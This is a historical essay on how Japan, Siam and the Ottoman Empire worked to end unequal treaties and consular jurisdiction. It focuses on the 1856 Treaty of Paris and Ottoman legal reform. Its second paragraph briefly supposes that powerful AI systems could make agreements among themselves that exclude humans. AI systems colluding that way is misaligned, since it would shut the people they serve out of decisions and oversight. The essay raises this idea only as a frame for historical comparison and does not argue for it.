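# How Japan, Siam and the Ottoman Empire sought admission to European international society

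## What admission meant: sovereignty, unequal treaties and the standard of civilization

In the nineteenth century the states of Europe, together with the United States and the republics of Latin America, treated one another as sovereign equals. Each ruled its own territory, and they exchanged diplomats and shared a body of law. Historians call this group European international society. Japan, Siam (now Thailand) and the Ottoman Empire (the predecessor of modern Turkey) were outside it, or only partly inside. None of the three became a formal colony, but all signed treaties that gave Europeans rights in their territory that their own subjects did not have in Europe. Between 1839, when the Ottoman government began a long programme of legal reform, and 1938, by which time the last foreign courts in Siam had gone, the three governments tried to win the full sovereignty that the European powers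 granted one another.

Japan, Siam and the Ottoman Empire now figure in an argument about artificial intelligence. Some writers expect that powerful AI systems could keep agreements among themselves and leave humans out, much as rival European powers divided other continents between them. The natural reply is that outsiders can earn or bargain their way in, and these three cases test that reply.

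### Who counted as a sovereign

*The Return of the Standard of Civilization* (Fidler 2001) traces international law to the system of sovereign states that emerged in Europe in the seventeenth century. These states regarded their model of sovereignty as universal but declined to apply it to most of Asia.

Cobbing writes in *A Victorian Embarrassment* that the new Latin American republics won full recognition, however unstable or corrupt they were, because Europeans assumed that they shared a common understanding of law. Cobbing also cites Hawai'i, a small island kingdom that converted to Christianity in 1820 and gained full sovereign rights in 1846 through treaties with Britain and France. Military strength cannot explain why Hawai'i was admitted and the Ottoman Empire was not.

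Europeans argued that the religion, customs and laws of non-Christian Asia were too different from their own. Montesquieu, among others, had encouraged the belief that Europeans deserved immunity from the laws by which oriental despots enslaved their subjects, and fears of torture were used to justify the privileges that Western governments then demanded in China, Siam and Japan. By the 1860s the argument relied less on Christianity and more on "civilization". Henry Stanley, a former British diplomat who had become a Muslim, noticed the change in 1865 and called "civilization" a pretext for aggression. The jurist Lassa Oppenheim later placed states such as Japan and Siam inside the family of nations for some purposes and outside it for others. Recognition (existing members accepting that a state holds a sovereign's rights) could therefore be partial. *A Conceptual History of Recognition*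 argues that British jurists used it to rank political communities, to the disadvantage of those ranked lowest.

The idea of sovereignty was changing. In the 1790s Edmund Burke could still defend overlapping systems of jurisdiction in India as normal. By 1836 the American jurist Henry Wheaton was teaching that the exclusive power to make civil and criminal law is an essential right of every independent state. By Wheaton's definition, a ruler who let foreign consuls judge foreigners was not fully sovereign, even if his ancestors had done the same for centuries without embarrassment.

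### Courts, tariffs and the clause that tied them together

Ottoman sultans exempted Venetian, Genoese and other merchants from local justice and placed them under their own consuls. Suleiman granted such terms to the king of France in 1536. These grants and treaties, which gave foreigners legal and tax privileges in the Ottoman Empire, are known as the capitulations. They began as favours from a ruler whom Europe feared. A treaty with France in 1740 turned the sultan's personal grant into a contract, and by the nineteenth century Europeans regarded the privileges as theirs by right.

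Extraterritoriality, or consular jurisdiction, exempted foreigners from local courts and had their own consuls try them. Western governments extended it from the Ottoman lands to China in the 1840s, Siam in 1855 and Japan in 1858. In 1860, for example, a bishop visiting Japan saw Englishmen gallop through crowded villages while people ran out of the way. Elsewhere a local magistrate would have fined such riders, but in Yokohama, the main port for foreign trade, only the British consul could try them. The consul put up a notice condemning the habit.

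The same happened in more serious cases. In November 1860 a young British trader, Michael Moss, broke the local laws against hunting and firearms near Edo (now Tokyo), then shot and badly wounded a Japanese guard while resisting arrest. The British consular court fined and deported him. Other merchants collected money to pay the fine. When the British minister tried to add three months in prison, the Supreme Court of Hong Kong overturned the sentence.

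In July 1858 Townsend Harris, the American consul-general, signed a commercial treaty with Japan that shows the system in legal form. "The World and Japan" Database prints it as the *Treaty of Amity and Commerce*. Under Article VI, American consular courts tried Americans for offences against Japanese people and punished them under American law. A Japanese merchant whose American customer did not pay also had to sue in the consular court. The treaty did not give Japanese consuls in the United States similar courts.

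The judge was usually the consul, an executive official with little or no legal training. Kayaoglu, in *Legal Imperialism*, counts forty-four Western courts in Japan's treaty ports in the mid-1880s, six of them British. For the Ottoman Empire he counts only the British courts, giving thirty-two in 1895 and sixty-six in 1900. A real doubling in five years seems unlikely, so the two figures may come from different ways of counting. Britain created a Supreme Court at Constantinople in 1857, which ranked above its local courts. A year later the court had a staff of twenty-two, including a judge, two policemen and two prison guards. Its appeals went to London.

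Fifteen Western states claimed jurisdiction over their citizens in the Ottoman Empire, and even small ones such as Belgium could enforce this claim. In July 1905 a bomb meant for the sultan killed twenty-six people. Charles Edouard Joris, a Belgian, confessed to preparing and placing it, and an Ottoman court sentenced him to death. Belgium insisted that only a Belgian consular court could try a Belgian. The Ottoman government gave way and released him. Kayaoglu takes such cases as evidence that the privilege came more from being Western than from being powerful.

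Exemption from local law also spread to protégés, the locals and other non-Westerners whom foreign consulates registered as under their protection. In the Ottoman Empire, registration put them beyond the reach of the sultan's courts. Many of Britain's protégés came from Malta and the Ionian Islands, and Cobbing quotes an official who remembered Greeks and Armenians obtaining English passports "under one pretence or another". Merchants also sought posts as part-time consuls, partly for the tax exemption and immunity. By one account, a resident of Damietta, in Egypt, represented fifteen or sixteen nations at once.

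The treaties also restricted tariffs. Article IV of Harris's treaty capped duties on American goods at the rates in an attached schedule, and once an importer had paid, Japan could not tax the goods again on their way inland. A government under such terms cannot raise customs duties to fund itself or to protect a new industry. The free trader Richard Cobden also saw the oddity of such limits. When Liverpool merchants asked for a five per cent limit on Chinese duties, he told the House of Commons in 1857 that he would like to see the same tariff at Liverpool. In *Mr. Bingham to Mr. Evarts* (1879), the American minister in Tokyo forwarded a report in which the city's chamber of commerce complained that the treaties had injured Japanese trade and industry.

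A most-favoured-nation clause, which promises one state whatever the other party grants to anyone else, made these terms very hard to undo. *The Most-Favored-Nation Treatment in Japan's Treaty Practice during the Period 1854–1905* (1976) quotes the British version, Article 23 of the treaty of 1858, which entitled Britain to "free and equal participation in all privileges, immunities, and advantages" that Japan gave to any other nation. Japan received no matching promise, although Harris offered one to cover Japanese in the United States. Accounts differ on whether the Japanese negotiators turned it down or Harris withdrew it when they insisted on export duties.

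If the United States agreed to let Japan raise its duties and Britain refused, British goods would still enter at the old rate, and American merchants would either lose business to them or claim the old rate back. No power therefore had much reason to go first. In 1878 the United States signed a convention with concessions on the tariff, but Article X of that *Treaty between Japan and the United States* postponed its effect until Japan had concluded similar agreements with all the other treaty powers. There were at least thirteen, going by the list of governments with similar tariff treaties in Bingham's 1876 dispatch, *Mr. Bingham to Mr. Fish*. A single refusal was enough to block the convention, and it never came into operation.

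The same most-favoured-nation clause also made it hard for Japan to win over the powers one at a time by offering each of them concessions. In 1888 Japan allowed Mexicans to live and trade anywhere in the country, a right it meant to grant only to foreigners who accepted Japanese jurisdiction. Britain argued in 1889 that Article 23 entitled British subjects to everything the Mexicans had received.

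Shahabuddin (2019), in *The 'Standard of Civilization' in International Law*, picks out extraterritoriality, the limits on tariffs and the one-sided most-favoured-nation clause in Harris's treaty. Treaties that contained these features came to be known as the unequal treaties, and treaty revision was the campaign to replace them with equal ones.

### The standard of civilization

European governments did not defend these arrangements as permanent. Lord Granville, the British foreign secretary, told visiting Japanese statesmen in 1872 that Britain would yield jurisdiction "in precise proportion to their advancement in enlightenment and civilization". However, nobody ever codified the criteria, as *The "standard of civilization" as an English school concept* points out, and in practice Europeans measured other countries against whatever form of government prevailed in Europe at the time.

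In 1984 Gerrit Gong reconstructed the standard of civilization from the practice of those who applied it. Prott (1987), reviewing Gong's *The Standard of 'Civilization' in International Society*, lists his five requirements. A civilized state had to guarantee life, dignity, property and freedom of travel, commerce and religion, especially to foreigners. It needed a reasonably efficient bureaucracy and some capacity to defend itself. It had to observe international law, including the laws of war, and have courts and published codes that gave justice to foreigners and natives alike. It had to maintain permanent diplomatic channels. It also had to conform by and large to the accepted "norms and practices" of civilized society, which ruled out suttee (the burning of a widow on her husband's pyre), polygamy and slavery.

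A determined government could work through the first four requirements by hiring jurists, publishing a legal code, opening legations and drilling an army, and foreigners could inspect the results. The last requirement was open-ended, because it referred to habits that Europeans mostly did not write down and could add to whenever they liked. The existing members of international society both set the standard and judged whether a country met it, and they had an interest in the result. Gong himself recognized that the standard was circular, because its norms were those of liberal Europe and a country that did not follow them counted as uncivilized for that reason.

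At a conference of international lawyers in Frankfurt in 1878, the Japanese diplomat Ueno Kagenori pressed the Western jurists to state the rules of entry. The English jurist Sir Travers Twiss gave something like an answer the next year, in a report to another body of lawyers on whether "Eastern nations" could join the community of international law. He found that these states shared the European sense of treaty obligation, but that it was too soon to end consular jurisdiction. Britain opened a new court of its own in Tokyo the same year.

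Fidler, following Gong, argues that the standard solved two problems for Western governments, the practical one of protecting their citizens' lives and property abroad and that of deciding which countries deserved legal personality at all. Tzouvala, whose thesis uses Japan and the Ottoman Empire as its case study, argues instead that the core demand was for centralized states that would guarantee capitalist relations of production. If the powers mainly wanted safe conditions for trade, a reforming government might satisfy them with good commercial courts, whereas a judgment about a whole society's worth could go on indefinitely.

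### Five kinds of admission

"Admission" to European international society could mean at least five things, and a state could hold one without the next.

- Keeping independence: no other power annexes the state or takes control of its foreign relations.
- A seat at conferences: the great powers treat the state as a party to their common business. The Ottoman Empire gained this on paper in 1856, when the Treaty of Paris admitted it to the Concert of Europe, the powers' practice of settling European questions together. The capitulations stayed in force.
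- Jurisdiction over foreigners: local courts try them under local law.
- Tariff autonomy: the state sets its own customs duties. Japan recovered its jurisdiction in 1899 and full control of its tariff only in 1911.
- Great-power rank: other states reckon with its wishes beyond its own borders, and it can demand from weaker countries the privileges it once had to concede. Japan was doing so early. Its treaty of 1898 with Siam secured consular jurisdiction and fixed tariffs there on the same footing as the Western powers, a year before the foreign courts in Japan closed.

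The dates for jurisdiction are the easiest of the five to establish. The table uses dates from Kayaoglu and Cobbing, who differ by one year on when consular jurisdiction ended in Siam and by two years on when it began in Japan.

| State | Consular jurisdiction begins | Landmark on the way | Consular jurisdiction ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoman Empire, later Turkey | By 1536 | 1856: entry to the Concert of Europe | 1923 |
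| Siam, later Thailand | 1855 | 1898: treaty with Japan | 1937 or 1938 |
| Japan | 1856 or 1858 | 1894: revised treaty with Britain | 1899 |

Japan accepted consular courts later than Siam and the Ottoman Empire but ended them sooner, after roughly four decades. Siam took about eight decades to end them, and the Ottoman Empire and its successor, Turkey, took nearly four centuries.

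## The Ottoman Empire and the Treaty of Paris, 1856

The Ottoman Empire was the first of the three states to receive a formal declaration of admission. The great powers made that declaration in March 1856, in the treaty that ended the Crimean War, and their reasons had more to do with Russia than with the state of Ottoman courts.

Russia and the Ottoman Empire had been at war since October 1853. On 30 November Russian naval guns killed about 3,000 Ottoman sailors at Sinope, on the Black Sea. *Der Friede von Paris 1856* (Baumgart 1972) argues that public anger over Sinope was decisive in bringing Britain and France into the war. Both governments also had a strategic interest, because they saw the Ottoman Empire's survival as necessary to the European balance of power. Britain also feared that a Russian advance on Constantinople would threaten its imperial communications. Austria did not fight,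 but in the summer of 1854 it put an army on the lower Danube, between the two sides.

That August, Britain, France and Austria set out Four Points as a basis for peace. *Paris, Congress and Treaty of 1856* lists among them a guarantee of Ottoman sovereignty and territory. Another point placed the Ottoman Christians under the protection of Europe in general, so that Russia could no longer claim to be their only protector. The allies therefore wanted both to defend the sultan's independence and to have a say in how he treated his subjects. On 16 January 1856 Russia agreed to make peace on their terms.

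### An edict ready for the congress

At first the allies wanted special guarantees for Christians. Ali Pasha, a leading Ottoman reformer, objected that these would infringe the sultan's sovereign rights, so the diplomats turned to a reform that would cover all his subjects equally. Davison (1963), in *The Hatt-i Humayun of 1856 and the Climate of Its Reception*, describes how the British, French and Austrian envoys met regularly throughout January 1856 with Ali, by then grand vizier, and his foreign minister, Fuad Pasha, to write it. The three governments wanted the text finished before the peace congress opened, so that Russia would have no hand in Ottoman reform and would face an accomplished fact. The sultan issued the edict in February, and the congress opened on the 25th.

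The edict confirmed the promises of 1839 and went well beyond them. Muslims and non-Muslims were to be equal in taxation, justice, military service, schooling and public employment. The sultan promised penal and commercial codes, and tribunals for more cases between Muslims and non-Muslims. He also forbade officials and private persons to use insulting names for any group of his subjects. Several of these promises match requirements on Gong's list. The edict of 1839 had appealed to the sacred law, but this one did not mention it or the Koran.

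Davison calls the edict "essentially made in Europe", although the Ottoman ministers accepted almost all of its points and got some of the demands softened. Ottoman statesmen who met to discuss how to apply it acknowledged that it was meant to satisfy European opinion. Reşid Pasha, who had drafted the edict of 1839 and was now out of office, called the new one the edict of concessions. He wanted gradual change without foreign interference, and he thought that mentioning the edict in a peace treaty injured the honour and independence of the state. His motives were mixed, since his former pupils now ran the government, and he was apparently telling European friends that the edict did not go far enough. But other reformers shared his complaint. One said that reform had been moving quickly until "this silly false move", which might set it back twenty years. Some Greek Christians also disliked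 the edict, because equality would put them on a level with the Jews.

### What Articles 7, 8 and 9 promised

In Article 7 of the *Treaty of Paris of 1856*, the rulers of Britain, Austria, France, Prussia, Russia and Sardinia declared the Sublime Porte, as Europeans called the Ottoman government, "admitted to participate in the advantages of the Public Law and System (Concert) of ...". "Public Law" meant the rules that European states treated as binding among themselves, and "System (Concert)" referred to the Concert of Europe. The article does not specify the advantages, and nothing in it gave the Ottoman government jurisdiction over French merchants or control of its own customs duties.

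In the article containing the territorial guarantee, each ruler promised to respect the independence and territorial integrity of the empire, and all of them together guaranteed "the strict observance of that engagement". On this wording, a revolt by the sultan's own subjects would not have been a breach, because the guarantee covered only the signatories' own promises. If one of the signatories broke the promise, the others would treat the matter as "a question of general interest". The article therefore obliged them to take notice of a breach, but not to send troops.

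If the Porte and another signatory, such as Russia, had a serious dispute, Article 8 required both to give the other parties a chance to mediate before using force.

Britain, France and Austria signed a stronger guarantee among themselves on 15 April 1856, which made any breach of the general treaty a cause for war. Baumgart's account of the negotiations casts doubt on how firm this guarantee was. Austria pushed for the agreement, Britain supported it, and Napoleon III of France signed with visible reluctance because he was now courting Russia. He rejected additional articles specifying the military measures the three powers would take. Two weeks later his foreign minister told the Russian delegate about the agreement and played down its importance.

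Article 9 described the reform edict as "emanating spontaneously" from the sultan's sovereign will, although three foreign envoys had spent January working on it. The powers recognized the "high value" of the sultan's decision to communicate the edict to them. They accepted that the communication gave them no right to interfere, together or separately, in the sultan's relations with his subjects or in the administration of his empire.

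Davison thinks that this wording saved Ottoman face. Augusti, in *What Kind of End for the Ottoman Empire?*, is much more suspicious. She regards admission to mere "advantages" as meaningless, and argues that the powers brought the edict into the treaty so that they could later intervene if the sultan failed to carry it out. Article 9 plainly forbids such intervention, but other articles support her suspicion. Wallachia, Moldavia and Serbia were self-governing principalities under the sultan's overlordship, and Articles 22 to 29 placed their rights under the powers' collective guarantee. No one, including the sultan, could intervene there with troops without the powers' prior agreement.

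Augusti's claim that the Ottomans could not understand what was happening to them is harder to accept, because Reşid objected to the link between edict and treaty at the time, and Ali had already fought off a version that singled out the Christians. Augusti also reports the opposite view of the historian Cemil Aydin, who considers the Crimean War a great success of Ottoman diplomacy because it won a Muslim dynasty a legitimate place among the European empires. In Aydin's account, the Ottomans accordingly did not support the Muslims who rose against British rule in India in 1857, and they accepted British, Russian, Dutch and French rule over Muslims as other empires accepted the sultan's rule over Christians.

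### Ali Pasha's protest

The treaty's thirty-four articles do not mention the capitulations, although Ali Pasha, who represented the sultan at Paris, raised them. Cobbing's *A Victorian Embarrassment* quotes his complaint that extraterritoriality created "a multiplicity of Governments within the Government" and was "an insuperable obstacle to all improvements". He also said it contributed to the obstacles to trade that the Europeans wanted to remove.

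British ministers already knew of this complaint. As foreign secretary in 1829, Lord Aberdeen had written that the privileges Russia had just obtained for its subjects in the empire were incompatible with any idea of a sovereign and independent prince. He attributed this to "the defective administration of justice by the Turkish Government". The delegates at Paris took a similar view. They agreed that the system caused problems and recommended changing it, but only if the Ottomans first reformed their law. They also promised a conference at Constantinople to discuss the matter, but it never met.

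Ali argued that the privileges prevented reform, but the powers would reduce them only after reform. Meanwhile, Britain improved its own side of the system with its Supreme Court at Constantinople. By 1867, about a decade after the empire's admission, a new Ottoman land code had given foreigners the right to own property in the empire, and European consuls still had their old rights. The Ottoman government started from this position when it drew up its later law codes and tried again to end the capitulations.

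### Had the empire been outside international law?

Most textbooks came to treat Article 7 as the moment when the empire became a subject of international law, with rights and duties under it. Ünyılmaz (2019), in *Avrupa Uygarlık Eşiğinde Bâbıâli*, traces this view through the jurists of the time. The German jurist August Wilhelm Heffter wrote in 1855 that European states applied international law to the Ottomans as policy, so far as circumstances allowed, rather than as a right. In his 1866 edition, he wrote that the empire had joined the European states. Oppenheim wrote in 1905 that with this admission international law had ceased to be a law only between Christian states.

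A. H. Smith disputed this in 1932. He argued that the empire had exchanged diplomats and made treaties with European powers for centuries, and that the general body of international law had been thought to apply to it. The supposed recognition made no practical difference. He suggested that Article 7 admitted the empire only to the specifically European group of states that people traced to the Vienna peace settlement of 1815.

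Because Smith gave no details of his evidence, Hugh McKinnon Wood went back to the diplomatic records of 1855 and 1856, and to older treaties and judgments, for *The Treaty of Paris and Turkey's Status in International Law* (1943). According to Ünyılmaz, Wood concluded that Article 7 was not an act of recognition and that the powers let the empire share the benefits of the Concert to maintain the balance of power.

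Some of Wood's evidence is very hard to reconcile with the textbook view that the Ottoman Empire stood outside the law of nations until 1856. The Ottoman peace treaty with Russia in 1774 gave the agents of Moldavia and Wallachia at Constantinople the protection of that law, and a treaty of 1791 did the same for the ministers that the Ottomans and Austrians sent to each other. It would be odd to agree such clauses with a state outside the law. Other evidence is mixed. In the parliamentary debates of 1856, one speaker said that Turkey had been "received under the common law of Europe", which supports the textbook view, while another spoke of its entry "into the European system", which supports Smith's. At the start of the century, the English judge William Scott had ruled that the inhabitants of the empire did not have "exactly the same Law of Nations with ourselves", and that his court would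 not hold them to its full rigour.

Defenders of the textbook view can answer that from 1856 the empire helped to write general treaties and later took part in the Hague peace conferences. That is a real change, but Smith's European group would also explain it, and the empire had already signed the Straits treaty of 1841 alongside the five great powers. Adanir (2005), in *Turkey's entry into the Concert of Europe*, offers a compromise in which the powers had in practice treated the empire as a state within European public law since the eighteenth century and said so formally in 1856. This seems to fit the record best, if one adds Scott's qualification that the treatment was never quite equal.

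The formal statement did not settle the matter even among lawyers. Two decades later the Institute of International Law, a society of leading jurists, was still debating whether the empire was fit for full legal personality. James Lorimer, one of its founders, and the Russian jurist Leonid Kamarowsky both thought that the powers should never have admitted the empire. Lorimer proposed that Europe seize Constantinople in order to civilize the Turks, and in 1896 Kamarowsky called the preservation of the empire an evil and an error.

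### The guarantee from 1856 to 1878

The Black Sea clauses were the first part of the treaty to fail. Article 11 closed the sea to warships "in perpetuity", and Article 13 forbade both Russia and the sultan to keep naval arsenals on its coast. The Spectator of 3 May 1856 reported that, as exceptions, each could keep six steamships of up to 800 tons and four light vessels of up to 200 tons there. The Ottoman Empire had been on the winning side, yet it accepted the same limits as Russia. Although the powers had called the closure perpetual, Russia repudiated the clauses fourteen years later, in 1870, and the Treaty of London cancelled them in 1871. This freed the sultan's navy as well as the tsar's.

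Russia and the Ottoman Empire did not fight again until 1877, which may have been due to Russia's condition after the Crimean War rather than to Article 7. In Baumgart's account, defeat had exposed the weakness of Russia's army and economy, and the new tsar's government turned to reform at home and avoided foreign commitments.

When Russia went to war in 1877, none of the three powers that had signed the agreement of April 1856 fought for the sultan. Russia won and dictated the Treaty of San Stefano. The other powers insisted on revising it at the Congress of Berlin in 1878, where Bismarck, who presided, explained that Russia's terms altered arrangements fixed by earlier European treaties. In *The European Concert in the Eastern Question* (1885), the jurist T. E. Holland compared the settlements of 1856 and 1878 and observed that in both, the powers denied that any one of them could settle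 the empire's affairs alone and asserted that they could do so together. To that extent, the powers kept the last promise of Article 7 by treating the war as a question of general interest.

They decided to break up much of Ottoman Europe. Romania, Serbia and Montenegro became independent. Bulgaria and Eastern Rumelia left the sultan's direct government, and Russia moved its frontier forward in Europe and Asia. Austria, which had asked for the agreement of April 1856, took over the administration of Bosnia and Herzegovina. Holland wrote that the empire's best friends were now "ready to consent to her dismemberment on a large scale", and that nobody spoke of guaranteeing its integrity any longer.

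The promise of non-interference did not hold either. In 1856 the sultan had communicated his edict to the powers as a voluntary act, but in the Treaty of Berlin he bound himself to religious toleration, reforms for the Armenians and specific arrangements for governing his remaining European provinces. Holland described the result as virtual tutelage, though he still listed the empire's admission to the Concert among the provisions in force.

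## Ottoman law reform and the capitulations, 1839–1914

The Ottoman government had already been reforming its law for seventeen years when the powers told Ali Pasha in 1856 that legal reform had to come first. It continued these reforms until the First World War, but foreigners kept most of their privileges throughout.

### The codes and where they came from

The Tanzimat reforms began with the edict of 1839, in which the sultan promised security of life, honour and property, and equal justice for subjects of every religion. Toprak notes in *From Plurality to Unity* that the edict's drafters blamed misrule on the lack of written laws that the public could consult. Islamic law was not a code, and each sultan's decrees depended on his will. The sultan could also have revoked the edict whenever he liked. The edict was partly meant for readers abroad. Augusti treats the promise of equality as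 an attempt to "satisfy and disarm" Europe and so prevent intervention.

A penal code followed in 1840. It required a public trial before any punishment but revived retaliation and blood-money, which make a killing partly a private matter between the killer and the victim's family. A second code in 1851 differed little. In 1858 the government replaced it with a code adapted from the French penal code of 1810. The new code stayed in force until 1926. Its first article still preserved the claims that Islamic law gave to victims' families, and this mixture of French and Islamic law caused clashes between the courts.

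Commercial law moved to French models earlier and more completely. Councils of Ottoman and foreign traders had settled disputes by custom for decades. In 1847 the government and the powers agreed on mixed tribunals, each with ten foreigners, ten Ottoman Muslims and ten Ottoman non-Muslims. The commercial code of 1850 was partly a translation of the French code of 1807, and it provided for interest payments. The codes of commercial procedure (1861) and maritime commerce (1863) were also basically French. According to Toprak, the Ottomans turned to the laws that foreigners already used under the capitulations, hoping the powers might then agree to give up their privileges.

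The Land Code, usually dated to 1858, mostly organized the empire's own rules on land. Foreigners gained the right to own land in 1867, but in return they had to take disputes over their real property to the ordinary Ottoman courts. This was one of the few formal reductions of the capitulations before 1914.

Many of the empire's ordinary courts were new Nizamiye courts, which were secular and under the Ministry of Justice. They took over criminal cases and most civil ones, except for matters of personal status such as marriage. They accepted the testimony of non-Muslims against Muslims and let each witness swear by his own faith. The older Islamic courts continued beside them, under the empire's highest religious official, until the First World War.

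Ottoman statesmen disagreed about which civil law the new courts should apply. Midhat Pasha, a liberal administrator, wanted the French civil code, which had already been translated into Turkish. The conservative jurist Cevdet Pasha instead led a commission that codified the rules of the Hanafi school, the branch of Islamic law that Ottoman judges followed. Its code, the Mecelle, was issued between 1869 and 1876. The Mecelle dealt mainly with contracts and other obligations, and none of its substance came from European law. Toprak argues that it was still a step towards secular law, because officials had to choose which religious rules would become state law.

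The constitution of December 1876 provided for basic rights, independent courts and a parliament with limited powers. The government proclaimed it on the day the European powers opened a conference in Constantinople about reforms in the Balkan provinces. Ottoman delegates argued that the constitution made the European powers' proposals unnecessary, but the powers did not accept this. Sultan Abdülhamid II suspended the constitution in February 1878.

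Of these measures, the constitution was the most obviously aimed at a foreign audience, at least in its timing. The commercial codes served both foreign and Ottoman merchants. The government also needed uniform laws for its own purposes, because it wanted to tax and rule its subjects directly rather than through their religious communities.

### Attempts to end the privileges

After Ali's failure at Paris, the government tried to limit the privileges piece by piece. The nationality law of 1869, the empire's first, required Ottoman subjects to get permission before taking another nationality. It was partly a response to the many subjects who escaped Ottoman courts by acquiring foreign papers.

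The Ottomans also gained authority over foreigners in criminal cases, although the treaties did not change. The historian Will Hanley, in an article for Jadaliyya, explains that large communities of poor European migrants had become a problem for their consuls. In the second half of the nineteenth century, the consuls let Ottoman courts prosecute foreigners. Under the capitulations, only consuls could carry out the sentences, but after the 1870s most foreign convicts served their time in Ottoman prisons.

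In October 1881 the Foreign Ministry tried to end the system outright in a circular to the European and American embassies. *Extraterritorial Consular Jurisdiction in the Ottoman Empire* reports that every embassy rejected it, arguing that the sultan could not annul treaties without the consent of all parties. Ali had argued in 1856 that the capitulations were one-sided grants, which the grantor could withdraw. Earlier practice supported him, because each new sultan had once had to renew them and could refuse if foreigners had abused their rights. But the powers had long regarded the grants as binding treaties, and the Ottomans had no court in which to contest this.

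In 1909, after a revolution had restored the constitution, the minister of justice hired Count Ostrorog, an expert in both Islamic and Western law, to help revise the commercial, maritime and procedural laws. These included the laws borrowed from France, which had gone out of date while the Ottomans waited for them to have an effect. The minister thought the capitulations could not be abolished all at once and saw the appointment as a first step.

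Kayaoglu, in *The Ottoman Empire's Elusive Dream of Sovereignty* (2010), describes the whole period from 1856 to 1914 as one of continuous refusal.

### Why better courts were so hard to build

The powers usually answered that the Ottoman legal system was not ready. In 1914 the American Journal of International Law, in the editorial pages that include *Bryan Peace Treaties*, described the traditional American policy of giving up extraterritoriality only after a country had made reforms and the United States was satisfied with the results.

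Foreigners had grounds for complaint. Blaisdell writes in *European Financial Control in the Ottoman Empire* that a provincial governor was responsible for both justice and tax collection and had constant opportunities to discriminate between Muslims and non-Muslims. Sir Edmund Hornby, who reported on the consular system for the British government, complained that nobody knew what law an Ottoman judge would apply. "It is to be found nowhere," he wrote, "because, indeed, it exists nowhere."

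But the privileges themselves made Ottoman courts worse, and most of the ten objections Ali raised in 1856 explained how. The authorities could not freely search a foreigner's person or home for evidence, and foreign witnesses often refused to appear. Consular judges favoured their own countrymen and were slow to give verdicts, which were often not enforced. Foreign courts also tried mixed criminal cases over which the capitulations gave them no jurisdiction.

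Suppose a thief in Constantinople hid stolen goods in a Frenchman's house, and the only witness was a Greek under British protection. The Ottoman judge might be unable to obtain the goods or the testimony, and would then have to let the thief go. A European observer could cite the acquittal as proof that Ottoman courts were unfit to try Europeans. The wealthier merchants, who had the most to gain from reliable courts, could avoid the Ottoman courts by registering with a consulate.

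Even when practice shifted towards the Ottoman courts, a single judgment could take away jurisdiction they had held for decades. In *Rex v. Lawson*, a British judge in the empire had to decide whether his court could try an Englishman accused by a Turk. He accepted that such cases customarily went to Turkish tribunals, but ruled that this custom did not annul treaty privileges.

This circle was hard to break, but it could be done. Japan also had to reform its law while consular courts operated in its ports, and it succeeded in ending those courts.

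### Belgium's claim to Edouard Joris

The bombing of July 1905 showed how little the codes had changed some European opinion. Joris, a Belgian who took part, had moved from Antwerp to Constantinople in 1901 and found work at a Singer sewing machine factory. An Armenian at the next workbench introduced him to the group planning to kill the sultan. *To Kill a Sultan* (Alloul, Eldem and de Smaele, 2018) identifies it as the Armenian Revolutionary Federation, which wanted to draw attention to the Ottoman Armenians and force the government to carry out reforms in eastern Anatolia. Hanley gives Joris a smaller part than Kayaoglu does, and regards his crucial contribution as ordering a carriage with a hollow space for the explosives. The police traced him through the carriage merchant's delivery ledger, and in December 1905 an Ottoman court sentenced him and three Armenians to death.

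A representative of the Belgian legation attended the trial but refused to take part in the judgment. Belgium then demanded that the Ottoman government hand Joris over for trial in Brabant, under an 1851 law on crimes committed by Belgians in "non-Christian countries". According to a letter from the Belgian deputy Georges Lorand, the foreign minister had at first rejected the legal argument and planned only to ask for clemency.

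The dispute depended largely on the Belgian-Ottoman treaty of 1838, whose French and Turkish texts differed. Under the French text, the Belgian minister or consul would judge accused Belgians. The Turkish text provided only for a Belgian officer to assist at the trial, according to *The Joris Case and the Turkish Capitulations* (1907), a comment in the American Journal of International Law.

Gabriel Noradounghian, a lawyer at the Ottoman Foreign Ministry, argued that judging and punishing were central to territorial sovereignty, and that a state could never transfer them to another. He also asked whether Belgium, a new state in 1838 with no important ties to the Ottoman Empire, could reasonably have demanded complete immunity for its citizens. Albéric Rolin, secretary-general of the Institute of International Law, replied that Belgium had its rights by treaty and by custom. He suggested that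 the Ottomans refused to accept those rights only because Belgium was too small to threaten them. In 1894 Rolin had called anarchism a crime against all states, but he did not think this obliged Belgium to leave an anarchist to an Ottoman court. The Greek jurist Nicolas Politis took the Ottoman side and found no support for Belgium's position in the treaties or in usage.

In January 1906 a Belgian legal journal insisted that the category of "non-Christian countries" remained necessary because Turkish law was simply the Koran. This was false for criminal law, which was the law at issue. The Ottoman penal code had been adapted from the French one nearly half a century earlier, and the Ottoman court of cassation, itself a European kind of institution, had confirmed the sentence on Joris.

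In February the Ottoman government refused to surrender Joris. A cable in the *New Zealand Herald* (1906) predicted that he would probably stay in prison indefinitely. The Ottomans could not easily execute him, because under a treaty Belgium was to carry out sentences on its own citizens, and Belgium had given up capital punishment decades earlier. The sultan pardoned him in December 1907, and he went home to a quiet life.

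Kayaoglu describes the pardon of Joris as the Ottoman government yielding. That seems too strong, because a pardon leaves the judgment in place, and the sultan never conceded that Belgium had the right to try Joris. The case is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears for Kayaoglu's view that being Western mattered more than being powerful. Still, Belgium got its citizen back in about two years, after a press campaign abroad had demanded his release.

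### Using the powers' own law

Noradounghian's argument was part of a wider effort. Palabıyık, in *International law for survival* (2014), traces the teaching of international law in the empire from 1859 and says that one of its purposes was to defend against extraterritoriality. Under Abdülhamid, the Foreign Ministry had an Office of Legal Counsel, whose lawyers wrote opinions on subjects ranging from the status of foreign residents to the laws of war. Noradounghian also published a collection of the empire's treaties in 1897.

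Ispahani (2018) argues in *Building Sovereignty in the Late Ottoman World* that Ottoman jurists adopted the concepts European jurists had used to exclude the empire, and used them to oppose European intervention. For example, European lawyers treated exclusive territorial jurisdiction as a mark of sovereignty that the Ottomans lacked, and Noradounghian cited it as a reason not to hand Joris over to Belgium.

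A good legal argument worked best when a powerful state also wanted the result. Genell and Smiley (2022) write in *War and Peace* that only European diplomacy and international law kept the empire from destruction and partition in the nineteenth century. But when Italy invaded Libya in 1911, Ottoman lawyers argued that the invasion was illegal and unprovoked, and no power intervened to reverse it. Italy kept the territory.

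### Debt and the loss of taxes

The government meanwhile lost control of part of its revenue. It had borrowed heavily in Europe since the Crimean War and defaulted in 1875. In December 1881, two months after the Foreign Ministry's circular on the capitulations, it settled with its creditors by creating the Public Debt Administration. Representatives of the bondholders, most of them European, ran the administration, which collected several Ottoman taxes, including those on salt, spirits and stamps, and used them to pay the debt. In return the creditors greatly reduced what the empire owed, and it could borrow again.

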